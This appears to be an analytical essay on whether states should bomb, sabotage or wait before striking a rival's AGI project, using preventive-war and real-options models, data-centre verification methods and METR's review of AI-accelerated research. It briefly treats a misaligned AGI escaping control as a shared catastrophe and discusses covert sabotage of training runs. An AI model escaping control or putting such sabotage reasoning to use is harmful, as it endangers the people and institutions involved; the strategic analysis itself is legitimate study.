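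Meduza's *Yandex admits it cannot restore nearly 3% of customer data* (2026) reports that Yandex had restored access to 97.16 per cent of customers' data by 10 November. The company blamed the loss of the rest on critical damage to equipment and on customers who had no backups on the platform. AWS customers in the Gulf had a similar experience. An AGI project would surely keep copies of a model worth billions in more than one place, so bombing a data centre would mostly take away computing power. How long this would delay the rival depends on how many spare chips it has and whether it can connect them somewhere else.

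Martin, by contrast, emphasises that data centres are large, impossible to move out of danger, and expensive and slow to replace. An attacker can therefore probably do a lot of damage to the buildings. The experience of 2026 supports that, but it gives much less reason to think that such damage would stop the project.

### Why these wars are a poor guide to starting one

In October 2026, Ukraine hit three Russian data centres in a week, and Russia responded with more conventional strikes rather than nuclear weapons. A leader might conclude from this that attacking a nuclear power's data centres is survivable.

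But Russia had few conventional threats left to make against Ukraine. It had invaded more than four and a half years earlier and was bombing Ukrainian cities, so Kyiv had to consider only what Russia would do in addition. Iran was in a similar position on 1 March, a day after its enemies had killed its supreme leader. Both countries risked little extra harm by hitting a data centre because they were already at war. An American or Chinese leader who attacked first would be responsible for the whole war that followed, including the part that neither government had intended.

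The targets were also less valuable. Martin reports an estimate from a Kremlin-aligned university that Russia is as much as three to five years behind the United States and China in AI, and he expects the strikes to have minimal effect on the global race. Losing Yandex's data centres was a nuisance and an embarrassment for the Kremlin, but it did not deprive Russia of its chance to dominate the century. A government that believed it was months from AGI might fight much harder over its data centre. If the victim shares the beliefs that make a strike attractive to the attacker, the strike is therefore more dangerous.

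Also, neither attacker was trying to prevent a future shift in power. Iran was lashing out during a war, and Ukraine described its strikes as retaliation. Both could tell their own people and their friends abroad that the enemy had started the conflict, which a state making a preventive attack could not do.

The events provide some evidence about the costs at the lower end. They suggest that retaliation in kind is likely, which should worry Washington in particular because American companies own so many data centres at home and abroad. They also show that civilians suffer when an attack hits a building that runs both AI and everyday services, as two of the Yandex sites did. Attacking a campus built only to train AI would disrupt civilian life less. The two wars offer almost no evidence about the 1 per cent in the earlier calculation, which accounted for 50 of the 75 units.

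### Sabotage instead of a strike

A leader who would not bomb the data centre might still agree to spoil its training run in secret. Covert sabotage is deniable, need not kill anyone, and is partly reversible. The attacker can stop after one operation without negotiating a ceasefire, and the victim can repair the damage and start again.

The difference in cost can change the decision. If we leave out the option of waiting and compare attacking only with never attacking, an attack is worthwhile when *e* × *p* × *L* is greater than its cost, *C*. Here *L* is the loss if the project is decisive and nobody stops it. We assume that *L* is 1,000 units, which treats a nuclear war as five times worse than a rival with a decisive advantage (some strategists would disagree). We also assume that an open strike has a 60 per cent chance of working and sabotage a 30 per cent chance. An open strike costs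 75 units. Sabotage costs the same if the victim traces it, but only 2 units if the victim never does. The last column shows how high *p* has to be before the attack is worthwhile.

| Attack | Chance it works (*e*) | Expected cost (*C*) | Worthwhile if *p* is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strike, 0.2% chance of nuclear war | 60% | 35 | 5.8% |
| Strike, 1% chance of nuclear war | 60% | 75 | 12.5% |
| Strike, 3% chance of nuclear war | 60% | 175 | 29.2% |
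| Sabotage, 10% chance that the victim traces it | 30% | 9.3 | 3.1% |
| Sabotage, 50% chance that the victim traces it | 30% | 38.5 | 12.8% |

With a 1 per cent chance of nuclear war and a 10 per cent chance of exposure, a leader who puts *p* between about 3 and 12 per cent should reject the strike and approve the sabotage, even though the sabotage is only half as likely to work. These numbers are invented, but there would still be a gap between the two thresholds if they changed considerably. Leaders could therefore postpone bombing but go ahead with sabotage. A leader might even order sabotage to postpone a strike, since the months the rival spends repairing a training run give the leader more time to find out what the project can do.

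The main attraction of sabotage is that the damage can be easy to reverse, but this is also one of its weaknesses, because the victim will reverse it. The attacker may then need to repeat the operation. If the victim has a 10 per cent chance of tracing each attempt, it has a 41 per cent chance of tracing at least one of five.

Sabotage may also fail against a project that expects it. The rival can cut its systems off from outside networks, vet its staff, store copies elsewhere and check its results for signs of tampering. If these precautions reduced the chance of success from 30 per cent to 3, sabotage would be worthwhile only if *p* were above 31 per cent, even if the chance of exposure stayed at 10 per cent. Below that threshold, the leader would have to choose between an open strike and more waiting. The most important projects are likely to be the best protected, so sabotage may work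 best against the projects that matter least. Some people see this as a reason to act early. Precautions can also make open strikes less effective, as the UAE's interest in underground data centres suggests.

The attacker also cannot count on secrecy. The table shows that once the victim has an even chance of tracing the operation, sabotage needs about as high a *p* as the strike does. The table may exaggerate the danger, because a government that finds corrupted files will probably respond less violently than one whose facility has been bombed. But if a Chinese AGI project broke down just before it succeeded, Beijing would not need much forensic evidence to suspect Washington. Training runs fail and data centres catch fire by accident, and a government expecting sabotage might mistake an accident for it. Washington could then face retaliation even if it had decided against sabotage.

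Escalation is hard to predict even when the victim identifies the right culprit. A government that finds an intruder in one computer network might fear that the same intruder has reached its military networks, and mistake an attempt to delay a training run for the start of a larger attack. A calmer government might only sabotage the attacker's AI companies in return.

A rival that is attacked could also try to build AGI faster. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum treat slowing down competitors as one of the two priorities of a state racing to AGI, and they argue that racing makes opponents more likely to race. So sabotage could persuade a rival that had been in no hurry, as China may have been until recently, that it needed AGI urgently and should build it somewhere safer from attack.

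## When is it worth waiting for better information?

A leader would not need to bomb or sabotage a rival's AI project if the rival promised not to exploit AGI and was sure to keep the promise. Political scientists who study preventive war have a good explanation of why nobody could be sure of that, even if everyone is honest.

War is costly and risky, so there should nearly always be a settlement that both sides prefer to fighting. *Rationalist explanations for war* (Fearon, 1995) gives two reasons why rational leaders sometimes fail to reach one. States hide how strong or determined they are to get better terms, and they can't always commit to keeping a deal.

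Preventive war comes from a commitment problem. A state that is growing stronger can offer its neighbour a generous deal today, but next year it will be able to demand more, and no court or police force will stop it. The neighbour has to choose between war now, at decent odds, and peace on worse terms later. Fearon stresses that the neighbour may attack even if it never expects the rising state to invade, because it fears the peace it will have to accept. The two states can go to war even if they agree about who is stronger and understand each other's motives perfectly.

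Fearon's example is 1914, when German leaders feared the growth of Russian military power. Russia could have promised not to push too hard in the Balkans, but a stronger Russia would have had a strong incentive to push anyway, and Austria would have had to accept it. Fearon thinks this fear made German leaders more willing to risk war, but he doesn't think it caused the First World War by itself.

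A Chinese promise about AGI would have the same weakness. Patell and Guest worry that a state's intentions may change as dominance comes within reach, but on Fearon's argument the promise could fail even if they don't. A government that wants a better deal over Taiwan today will still want one when it has AGI, and will then be able to insist on it. Fearon's solution is for the rising state to give away some of its new strength. In classical European diplomacy, a state that gained territory sometimes let others make compensating gains. The equivalent here might be to share access to the AGI, though the other side would have to trust that it was getting access to the real system.

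Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, showed that bargaining breaks down when power shifts from one round to the next by more than the two states save by not fighting. In a simple version, the rising state's chance of winning a war goes up by Δ, and a war destroys a fraction *d* of whatever the two are fighting over. If both states care enough about the future, the declining state prefers to fight now when Δ(1 − *d*) is greater than *d*. If war would destroy a fifth of what is at stake, the declining state therefore prefers to fight when its rival's chance of winning would otherwise rise by more than 25 percentage points. If war would destroy half, no rise is large enough to make the declining state prefer fighting.

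That is somewhat reassuring about nuclear powers, although Powell's model assumes that the winner gets everything that survives, which fits nuclear war poorly. The speed of the shift also matters, because the same shift spread over twenty rounds may never be large enough in any one of them to justify fighting. AGI that arrived gradually would be less dangerous in this respect than AGI that arrived in six months.

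People who apply this theory to AI disagree about how great the risk of war is. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* concludes that commitment problems in particular create a significant risk of war before one state builds superintelligence. In *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Burdette and Demelash (2025) judge that the probability of war is low in absolute terms. They think a state is more likely to fight to preserve its own monopoly on AGI than to prevent another state's.

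### A rule for attacking

Fearon and Powell assume that everyone knows the shift in power is coming, but the leader with the six-month warning has to allow for the chance that the project is harmless.

Suppose the leader must choose today, for good, between attacking and never attacking. A leader who never attacks suffers the loss *L* whenever the project turns out to be decisive, so the expected loss is *p* × *L*. A leader who attacks pays *C*, and still suffers *L* if the project was decisive and the attack fails. The expected loss is then *C* + *p* × (1 − *e*) × *L*. Attacking gives the smaller loss when

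*p* × *e* × *L* > *C*

The harm that an attack can be expected to prevent, *p* × *e* × *L*, has to exceed its cost, *C*. The earlier comparison of strikes and sabotage used the same rule. The break-even value of *p* is therefore *C*/(*e* × *L*). If *L* is 100, *C* is 10 and *e* is 0.8, the break-even probability is 12.5 per cent, so someone fairly confident that the project will come to nothing could still favour attacking it.

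Because *p* already discounts the benefit of attacking for uncertainty, objecting that the benefit is speculative isn't enough. A better objection is that *C* may be too low. If the leader counts only losses to the attacker's own side, *C* excludes harm to the people in and around the data centre. Including that harm raises *C* and with it the break-even probability. Some people will also think it wrong to kill anyone for what their government might do later, regardless of the values of *p* and *C*.

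The rule also leaves out waiting, which is the option that most advisers will actually recommend.

### Watching a programme that is partly hidden

Governments can shift the balance of power by deciding to build weapons, and their enemies see only some of what they are doing. *Known Unknowns* (Debs and Monteiro, 2014) models a state that chooses whether to pay for a military programme that will make it stronger only after a delay. If its adversary can see the choice perfectly, there is no war, because the adversary's threat to attack deters the state from starting the programme. If the adversary might miss it, the state may be tempted to build in secret and reveal the finished weapon. The adversary knows this, and may attack without conclusive evidence that a programme exists.

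Debs and Monteiro (2013) argue in *What Caused the Iraq War?* that war is more likely when information is worse and when the shift in power is larger relative to the cost of preventing it. They use this cost to explain why the United States invaded Iraq but not North Korea, which could have done far more damage in return.

In Debs and Monteiro's model, thin evidence gives the rival a reason to hide its work and the attacker a reason to fear that the next warning will come too late. This complicates the argument for delay, which treats thin evidence as a reason to wait. The model's optimistic result, that the threat of attack deters programmes the attacker can see, probably transfers badly to AGI. A nuclear weapons programme has few other uses, but a company may train a better AI system to sell it, so the threat of attack would have to outweigh the profits too. Even an observer who could see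 every chip might not know what the finished system could do.

*A Dynamic Theory of Nuclear Proliferation and Preventive War* (Bas and Coe, 2016) models a state that imperfectly observes a rival's efforts and progress towards nuclear weapons. Unless the two make a deal, the watching state waits while the programme seems far from success and attacks when success seems imminent. Chance determines when the programme advances and when the watching state finds out, so the rival may surprise it with a finished weapon, or it may fight a mistaken war over progress the rival had not made. Bas and Coe prove that if the rival gets the weapon, the watching state offers terms that reflect the rival's new strength, and the rival accepts them without a fight.

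Waiting early on is sensible because it adds very little risk. A programme with several hard steps left will not produce a weapon next month, and it may well fail on its own, in which case the watching state will have avoided a war by waiting. The six-month warning, if it is accurate, comes near the end, when the watching state in the model stops waiting. But if AGI emerges gradually, a leader might have trouble telling when that point has come.

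Waiting also changes the rival's incentives. In another article, Bas and Coe find that deals to stop a nuclear programme are most likely when the programme is rudimentary or when it seems close to success, and unlikely in between. Because a late deal has to be more generous, a state that expects one will turn down an early offer and keep building. By the same reasoning, a leader known for waiting until the last moment could encourage a rival to bring an AGI project close to success in order to get a better deal for stopping.

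Better intelligence would not necessarily reduce tensions. According to Chicago Policy Review's *Nuclear Dynamics and Conflicting Effects of Foreign Policy Initiatives*, Bas and Coe's work implies that improved intelligence, sabotage and a stronger capacity to strike can all discourage some states from seeking nuclear weapons while encouraging others.

*Attacking the unknown weapons of a potential bomb builder* (Jelnov, Tauman and Zeckhauser, 2017) adds inspections. A state that suspects its enemy of building a bomb can demand to see the enemy's facilities. If the enemy refuses, the state must decide whether to attack, with only an imperfect intelligence system to guide it. The refusal is hard to interpret because only the enemy knows whether inspections would harm it a lot or fairly little. In this model, the state acts cautiously when its intelligence is fairly accurate and aggressively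 when it is less accurate, probably because finding no sign of a bomb is more reassuring when the intelligence is good.

### Why postpone an attack that is worth making?

Economists have studied a similar problem since the 1970s, mostly in decisions about developing wilderness or building factories. Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974), considered land that someone could either develop now or leave wild. Development would destroy the wilderness permanently, but land left wild could still be developed later. They showed that waiting can be right even when development has the higher expected value and the decision-maker isn't averse to risk, because people may learn that the wilderness is worth more than they thought.

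Claude Henry reached a similar conclusion in the same year, in *Investment Decisions Under Uncertainty*. A planner who replaces every uncertain quantity with its average, and then picks the option that looks better, will choose the irreversible one too often. The rule for attacking also averages over the cases in which the project is decisive and those in which it is harmless, as if the leader could never find out which was true.

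In *The Value of Waiting to Invest* (1986), Robert McDonald and Daniel Siegel calculated when a firm should pay for an irreversible project whose value fluctuates. They found that, under reasonable assumptions, the firm should often wait until the project is worth about twice what it costs. An attack expected to prevent 11 units of harm and cause 10 would satisfy the rule for attacking, but a firm would usually wait if a factory had the same ratio of value to cost.

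Ben Bernanke's *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Cyclical Investment* (1983) explains why waiting can be valuable. By its "bad news principle", only possible bad news affects whether to invest now or wait. If the news turns out to be good, the investor would have been glad to have invested already. Waiting helps only if the news is bad, because the investor still has the money. For a leader considering an attack, news that the project was harmless and war was unnecessary would count as bad because it undermines the case for attacking.

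### How likely must it be that the chance will last?

Suppose, for example, that *L* is 100, *C* is 10, *e* is 0.8 and *p* is 0.3. A leader who never attacks has an expected loss of 0.3 × 100 = 30. A leader who attacks now loses 10 for certain and has a 6 per cent chance of suffering the full loss of 100 anyway, for a total expected loss of 16. The attack prevents 24 units of expected loss and adds 10, so it is clearly worthwhile by the simple rule.

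Now suppose that a leader who waits will find out for certain whether the project is decisive. With probability *q*, an attack will still be possible when the answer arrives. Seven times in ten the project turns out to be harmless and the leader loses nothing. Three times in ten it is decisive. If there is still time, the leader attacks and expects to lose 30, which is the 10 for the attack plus a 20 per cent chance of losing 100. If it is too late, the leader loses the whole 100. The expected loss from waiting is therefore

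0.3 × [30*q* + 100 × (1 − *q*)] = 30 − 21*q*

Waiting has a lower expected loss than attacking today when *q*, the probability of still being able to attack later, is more than two thirds. A leader who is 90 per cent sure of still having the chance should wait, because the expected loss is about 11 from waiting and 16 from attacking today. This is true even though attacking today is far better than never attacking.

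Comparing waiting with attacking now gives the same result more intuitively. In the 70 per cent of cases where the project is harmless, waiting avoids the 10 units that would be lost by attacking, an average gain of 7. In the other 30 per cent, the leader gives up an attack worth a net 70 if the chance to attack disappears. If it is certain to disappear, the average loss from waiting is therefore 21. The leader should wait if 21 × (1 − *q*) is less than 7.

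This example also illustrates Bernanke's principle, because the 7 saved by waiting depends only on the harmless cases. If *L* were 1,000 instead of 100, waiting would still save 7, but losing the chance to strike would mean forgoing 237, so *q* would have to be above 0.97. Raising the stakes always weakens the case for waiting. The case is stronger when war is more costly. If *C* were 20 and *L* were still 100, *q* would only have to be above 0.22.

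Confidence that the project is dangerous weakens the case for waiting too, as the table shows.

| *p* | Loss if the leader never attacks | Loss if the leader attacks now | Loss if the leader waits | Waiting is best if *q* is above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 20 | 14 | 20 − 14*q* | 0.43 |
| 30% | 30 | 16 | 30 − 21*q* | 0.67 |
| 60% | 60 | 22 | 60 − 42*q* | 0.90 |
| 90% | 90 | 28 | 90 − 63*q* | 0.98 |

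An adviser who puts *p* at 5 per cent is below the break-even point of 12.5 per cent and should oppose attacking now, whatever the value of *q*. One who puts *p* at 50 per cent should agree to wait only if *q* is above about 0.86. If the two disagree about whether to wait, it may be because they judge the project differently.

The threshold for *q* depends only on *p* and the break-even probability, not on the units. The open strike with an expected cost of 75 also breaks even at 12.5 per cent, so when *p* is 30 per cent, waiting again wins only if *q* is above two thirds. If the chance of nuclear war is 3 per cent instead of 1, waiting wins whenever *q* is above 0.04, which is almost always. For sabotage with a 10 per cent chance of exposure, waiting wins only when *q* is above about 0.93, because avoiding an unnecessary operation would save little.

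The relevant *q* is the chance that an attack will still be possible when the answer arrives, which may be long after the next meeting. Suppose there is a 5 per cent risk each month that the opportunity to attack disappears. Every month, the advisers can truthfully say that the leader will very likely still be able to attack next month. But the opportunity has only a 66 per cent chance of lasting eight months, just under the two thirds that the example requires. At a *p* of 60 per cent, it is worth waiting one month for the answer but not two.

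A leader might also hope to learn how much loss the attack itself would cause, as well as more about the project. Suppose the loss of 10 used so far is an average of a 90 per cent chance of losing 5 and a 10 per cent chance of losing 55. A leader who could find out which it would be, while learning nothing more about the project, would attack if the loss were 5 and refrain if it were 55. That would cut the expected loss from 16 to 12.9, and it would be worth waiting for if *q* were above about 0.82. But the leader is unlikely to learn whether the rival would go to war from another month of intelligence, and would mostly find that out by attacking.

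### When the answer is unreliable

No agency will give a perfect answer. Suppose instead that the agency has a 70 per cent chance of raising the alarm if the project is decisive, and a 20 per cent chance of raising a false alarm if it is harmless. The leader plans to attack only if the agency raises the alarm. *p* is still 0.3, and *q* is 0.9.

When the project is decisive, the leader gets a warning in time with probability 0.7 × 0.9 = 0.63. The expected loss is 30 in those cases and 100 in the rest, so the average is 55.9. When the project is harmless, the leader attacks it by mistake with probability 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.18 and loses 10, so the average loss is 1.8. The expected loss from waiting is therefore 0.3 × 55.9 + 0.7 × 1.8, or about 18. Attacking now is better, with an expected loss of 16. With a perfect answer and the same *q*, the expected loss from waiting would have been about 11.

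The agency's signal is too weak to change what the leader ought to do. If the agency reports nothing, the probability that the project is decisive falls from 30 per cent to about 14 per cent, which is still above the break-even point of 12.5 per cent. On these numbers, the leader should attack whether the agency raises an alarm or not, so there is no point in waiting for its report. This would be true even without the 10 per cent risk of losing the chance to attack. If *q* were 1, following the agency's advice would still mean an expected loss of 16.7.

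*Confronting an Enemy with Unknown Preferences* (Jelnov, Tauman and Zeckhauser, 2018) models a state deciding whether to attack an enemy that may be building a nuclear bomb. The enemy may refuse inspections to deter an attack, or even to provoke one and win support at home and abroad. In the model, there is some chance that the enemy builds no bomb, the state's intelligence correctly finds none, and the state attacks anyway.

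In the example, missed warnings do more harm than false alarms. Raising the detection rate by one percentage point helps as much as cutting the false alarm rate by three. Eliminating false alarms would reduce the expected loss from waiting only to 16.8, which is not enough to make waiting the better choice. Raising detection from 70 to about 81 per cent would be enough. A leader who wants to wait should therefore care most about whether the intelligence agency would notice a decisive project. An agency that was recently embarrassed by a false alarm may care more about avoiding another one.

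The same poor signal would be worth waiting for if the leader had started with more doubt. With *q* at 0.9, waiting for the signal is the best choice for any *p* between about 4 and 24 per cent. Below that range, even an alarm would not justify an attack, and above it, the leader does better to attack at once.

### Waiting can be irreversible too

The main objection to using Arrow and Fisher's argument here is that a leader who waits may lose the chance to attack, while the developer in their example can always build next year.

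Economists faced the same problem with climate change. In *Fundamental Irreversibilities in Stock Externalities* (1996), Charles Kolstad described two irreversible mistakes a government could make. Greenhouse gases stay in the atmosphere for a long time, which is a reason to cut emissions before the science is settled. But a country that builds expensive equipment to cut emissions can't recover the money if warming turns out to be mild, so it also has a reason to wait. Which reason is stronger depends partly on how long the gases and the equipment last.

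Alistair Ulph and David Ulph, in *Global Warming, Irreversibility and Learning* (1997), found that the prospect of learning more could justify either higher or lower emissions today. The permanence of past emissions makes a clear case for early cuts only if, roughly, a government that later learned the damage from warming would be as bad as it had feared would want to take gas back out of the air but couldn't.

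The leader faces the same kind of problem. Losing the chance to attack matters only if the leader would later want to attack, which is when the project is decisive. The example therefore multiplies the harm from a lost chance by *p* and the harm from a needless war by 1 − *p*. Irreversibility doesn't favour striking or waiting until someone has quantified both mistakes. People who invoke the precautionary principle for or against striking have usually considered only one of them.

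The two mistakes may not be equally permanent. Countries have recovered from terrible conventional wars within a generation or so, but they might not recover from a nuclear one. A decisive advantage might last for ever, or until the other side stole the technology. Waiting is also easier to justify if the leader uses the time to limit the harm a decisive rival could do. Suppose that espionage, tougher military networks and a stronger AI industry at home would reduce the loss caused by a rival's decisive advantage from 100 to 60, whether or not the leader attacked. The expected loss would then be 13.6 from attacking now and 18 − 11.4*q* from waiting, so waiting would be better if *q* were above 0.39, compared with 0.67 without these measures.

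### Does rivalry destroy the value of waiting?

Unlike a wilderness facing development, a rival can respond while the leader waits. Powell observes that a state that bargains when it could have attacked gives its adversary the chance to strike first, which in itself shifts power towards the adversary. A rival that guesses the leader is considering an attack can also use the delay to take precautions or speed up its project, which reduces *q* or *e*.

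How far this holds depends on how much a side gains by moving first. Fearon doubts that the fear of a first strike often causes a war by itself. Even in July 1914, when European leaders apparently held extreme views about the advantage of attacking first, they did not conclude that one side would eventually attack whatever the diplomats agreed. They had been at peace with the same weapons a month earlier. Fearon thinks such advantages mostly make other causes of war worse by narrowing the range of deals both sides would accept.

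Tan (2025) makes a much stronger claim about AGI in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, the first draft of which circulated in December 2025 as *The Suicide Region*. Tan, a finance scholar, wanted to explain why the United States and China are speeding up when standard investment theory predicts delay for irreversible projects with very uncertain outcomes. Even in a winner-take-all race, firms may all hold back if the uncertainty is great enough.

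In Tan's model, two states are racing to deploy AGI. If the system is safe, the first to deploy it gets nearly all the benefit. If it escapes control, it causes a catastrophe that hurts both states equally, whoever built it. Suppose deployment costs 10, the system has an 80 per cent chance of being safe, and a catastrophe would mean a loss of 200 for each state. A state that deploys first expects to gain 80 per cent of the prize, minus 40 for the risk of catastrophe and 10 for deployment. A state that lets its rival go first gets none of the prize and still bears the 40. Because the 40 applies either way, deploying first is better than coming second whenever the prize is worth more than 12.5, but it is better than neither state deploying only if the prize is worth more than 62.5.

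Tan calls the range between those two values the suicide region, where each state deploys a system that it expects to leave it worse off. A worse catastrophe widens this region. If each state would lose 1,000, the higher threshold rises to 262.5 while the lower one stays at 12.5. Tan concludes that the value of waiting is effectively zero, and that even a frightening accident would not slow the race unless it changed the payoffs. A state that thinks its own safety work is better than its rival's has a further reason to hurry.

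The algebra is right, but the conclusion depends heavily on what "waiting" means. Tan compares deploying first with letting the rival deploy instead, at the same moment and with the same chance of disaster. If waiting meant that nobody deployed for another year, the risk of catastrophe would differ between the two options and would not cancel out. Tan defends the assumption by saying that the race is already under way. A RAND study by Abraham, Kavner and Moon, which Tan discusses, looks at states that can still choose whether to race, and finds that mutual restraint can be stable if the danger from misaligned AI exceeds the advantage of being first. Tan also leaves valuing the option to wait to future research. The thresholds come from comparing payoffs at the moment of deployment, so the paper gives a reason why rivalry might eliminate the value of waiting but does not measure that value.

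More importantly for the six-month warning, Tan analyses investment in AGI and its deployment, not attacks on someone else's project. The result does not carry over to attacks because their costs still affect the decision. If the leader attacks and the rival retaliates, the leader suffers harm that holding back might have avoided. Tan draws the same contrast with a nuclear standoff, in which a state that refrains from a first strike survives, so the more destructive a war would be, the more the state would have to gain before it struck first. A leader considering bombing a data centre in a nuclear-armed country is much closer to that position, so the prospect of a terrible war can deter it from attacking even if the risk of a terrible accident doesn't slow the race to AGI.

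Some of Tan's other points do apply. If the winner takes everything, *L* is very large, which makes a lost chance worse. Sharing the prize reduces *L*. In the example where a catastrophe means a loss of 200, guaranteeing the state that comes second about 44 per cent of the benefits would remove the incentive to deploy too early. The guarantee would also give a leader less reason to attack, but it would face Fearon's problem, because the winner would have to keep the promise after winning.

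In Tan's discussion of monitoring, a state that could verify that its rival was years from AGI could stop racing and take its time over safety. If the same monitoring showed that the rival was close to AGI, the state might rush out an unsafe system of its own to avoid losing. A leader able to attack could also respond that way, but would have much less time to decide than if the rival were years away.

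## Would the answer arrive before the chance to attack is gone?

While intelligence agencies spend another month trying to find out whether the rival's project is decisive, the rival is putting it beyond the reach of an attack. The probability *q* that an attack will still be possible when the answer arrives depends on whether the agencies or the rival finish first.

### What can a foreign government see?

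A very large data centre is hard to hide. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) compares the power use of a site with hundreds of thousands of AI chips to that of a small city. The chips turn that electricity into heat, which analysts can look for in infrared images, and they can look for the site's power lines in satellite photographs. Even a secret government project has probably bought its chips through suppliers that someone can trace.

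Smaller sites are easier to hide. According to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips draw about 130 megawatts (MW). Thirteen sites of 10 MW each could run the same number of chips. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) cites a 2023 estimate that the world had between 335 and 1,325 data centres above 10 MW, probably an undercount because it missed some in China. An agency would have to work out which thirteen belonged to the project. From outside, the power use of a 0.1 MW data centre looks like that of a hotel or a large supermarket. But the project would need 1,300 data centres of that size, and coordinating one training run across so many would be very difficult.

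A government could also power a large site in secret by using naval reactors instead of the public grid. According to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, the reactors on some aircraft carriers produce up to the low hundreds of megawatts.

An agency that has found the building still has to learn what is happening inside. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) suggests that the pattern of power use may show whether the chips are developing a new model or running an existing one for customers. It would not show how good the new model is. Anyone can test a model once a company releases it, but the company may have finished it months earlier, and it may never release its best one. A leader would most like to know about the project's algorithms, its unreleased models and how fast its researchers are working, but the agency would probably need a spy,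 a whistleblower or access to the project's computers to find out.

### Missed warnings and false alarms

MAIM relies on rivals noticing when to sabotage each other. Arnold argues in AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) that they often wouldn't. Hendrycks and his co-authors focus on computing power, chips and data centres, but better algorithms, model designs or ways of learning from data could matter as much. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, which cost much less to develop than leading American models. Senior officials from both the Biden and Trump administrations said R1 surprised them.

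Watching only the hardware could lead a country to attack needlessly or to miss a real threat. In Arnold's examples, Washington might see China stockpiling chips for a national cloud computing service and sabotage the effort by mistake, or might overlook a powerful new model design and do nothing. Both countries have many labs to watch, and either might spread false information to make its progress look slower. Spying to follow a project is also hard to distinguish from spying to steal it, so trying to get better evidence could itself cause a confrontation.

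Officials were surprised at how cheaply DeepSeek, a Chinese company, had come close to the American leaders, and they found out because it published its model. That suggests a rival may be closer behind than the agencies think. It is weaker evidence that a rival could get far ahead unnoticed, since a large lead would probably take a lot of chips as well as good ideas.

Political scientist Sarah Kreps argues in the collection by Kreps and colleagues that the uncertain period before AGI is more dangerous than AGI itself. Inspectors can count missiles, but a developer can copy code, hide it or disclose only some of it. Governments that can't tell what a rival has tend to assume the worst, and striking soon may then seem safer than facing a stronger rival later. Kreps compares this with the years from 1945 to 1962, when the United States and the Soviet Union knew little about each other's capabilities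 and had crises over Berlin, Korea and Cuba. She proposes reaching AGI quickly and fairly openly to reduce the danger.

Shortening the period of uncertainty reduces the total risk of a mistaken attack only if it doesn't raise the annual risk too much. Suppose the period lasts 20 years, with a 2 per cent chance each year that someone attacks by mistake. The total risk is then about 33 per cent. Cutting the period to two years lowers that total unless the annual risk rises above about 18 per cent. Such a ninefold rise is conceivable if every government expects the race to end within months.

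Kreps assumes that governments can see published evaluations and the scale of training runs, and that full AGI is 15 to 30 years away. In the same collection, Miles Brundage predicts that by the end of 2027 computers will do almost every economically valuable computer task better and more cheaply than people. If Brundage is closer to the truth, the dangerous period will be short, but governments will have very little time to arrange the openness that Kreps's argument depends on.

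### What could an outsider learn?

A recent investigation gives some idea of how much openness would be enough. METR, an independent group that evaluates AI systems, spent eleven weeks between August and October 2026 examining whether AI was speeding up research at Anthropic, the American company that makes Claude. The team reviewed performance data on released and unreleased models, figures on computing power and staffing, and employee surveys, and interviewed roughly 15 employees (Lorica, 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*). A foreign intelligence service could hardly expect a rival's lab to give it this much access.

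METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about 1.9 times as fast as before. But Lorica notes that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 if one includes other companies' models. The difference would matter to a leader, because progress that once took three years would take about 33 months at the bottom of that range and about a year at the top. Anthropic also kept improving its models during the eleven weeks METR worked, and at the main estimate it made as much progress in that time as it would once have made in 21 weeks.

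The public learned less than METR did. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, because it could help other developers go faster. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the missing material includes estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. A foreign leader would want this material to judge whether the pace would last and how soon the next model would arrive. Arnold's worry about spying applies here too, because evidence that would help a rival judge whether to be afraid would also help it catch up.

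METR reported that its researchers and Anthropic's were significantly uncertain even with the full evidence, and that much of the material Anthropic redacted had several plausible interpretations.

People without inside access had been trying to answer the same question. In July, Kwa (2026) started from Anthropic's published figure that its staff were adding eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. If the code was as good as before, standard economic models implied that AI coding tools had more than doubled researchers' output, although some of Kwa's colleagues at METR disagreed. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd looked at the revenue of leading AI companies, which grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an eightfold annual rate in early 2026. Much of that acceleration came from Anthropic, which was growing faster than OpenAI and becoming a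 larger share of the total, so revenue is weak evidence about the speed of research.

Unreleased models showed that the pace of AI progress had changed, according to Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, but someone who looked only at released models could still argue that it hadn't, apart from one jump. METR's own team had not expected a substantial acceleration, and the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times. If specialists in the same country as the company that built the models were that far off, a foreign agency could easily be too.

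A moderate change in the models could also come from a much larger change in how people work, as Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. AI improves through more computing power and better algorithms. If computing power grows no faster than before, algorithms have to improve perhaps two to three times as fast to double the overall pace. Finding better algorithms takes both researchers' labour and computing power for experiments. In a simple model where the two matter equally, progress rises with the square root of labour, so that speed-up requires the equivalent of four to nine times the labour. New ideas also get harder to find, so Cotra guesses that the figure is now about ten. These assumptions are uncertain, but Anthropic's staff informally report a similar gain of about twelve times. An agency that could see only the models might greatly underestimate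 how far a project had automated its research.

It might also find out late. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR judges it plausible that the models Anthropic had on 15 July had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. The public could not read that judgment until November, and a delay of almost four months would use up most of a six-month warning. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that Anthropic's public risk report in August described the speed-up as "not yet by a factor of 2", while the private version said it was plausible that the company had passed that point.

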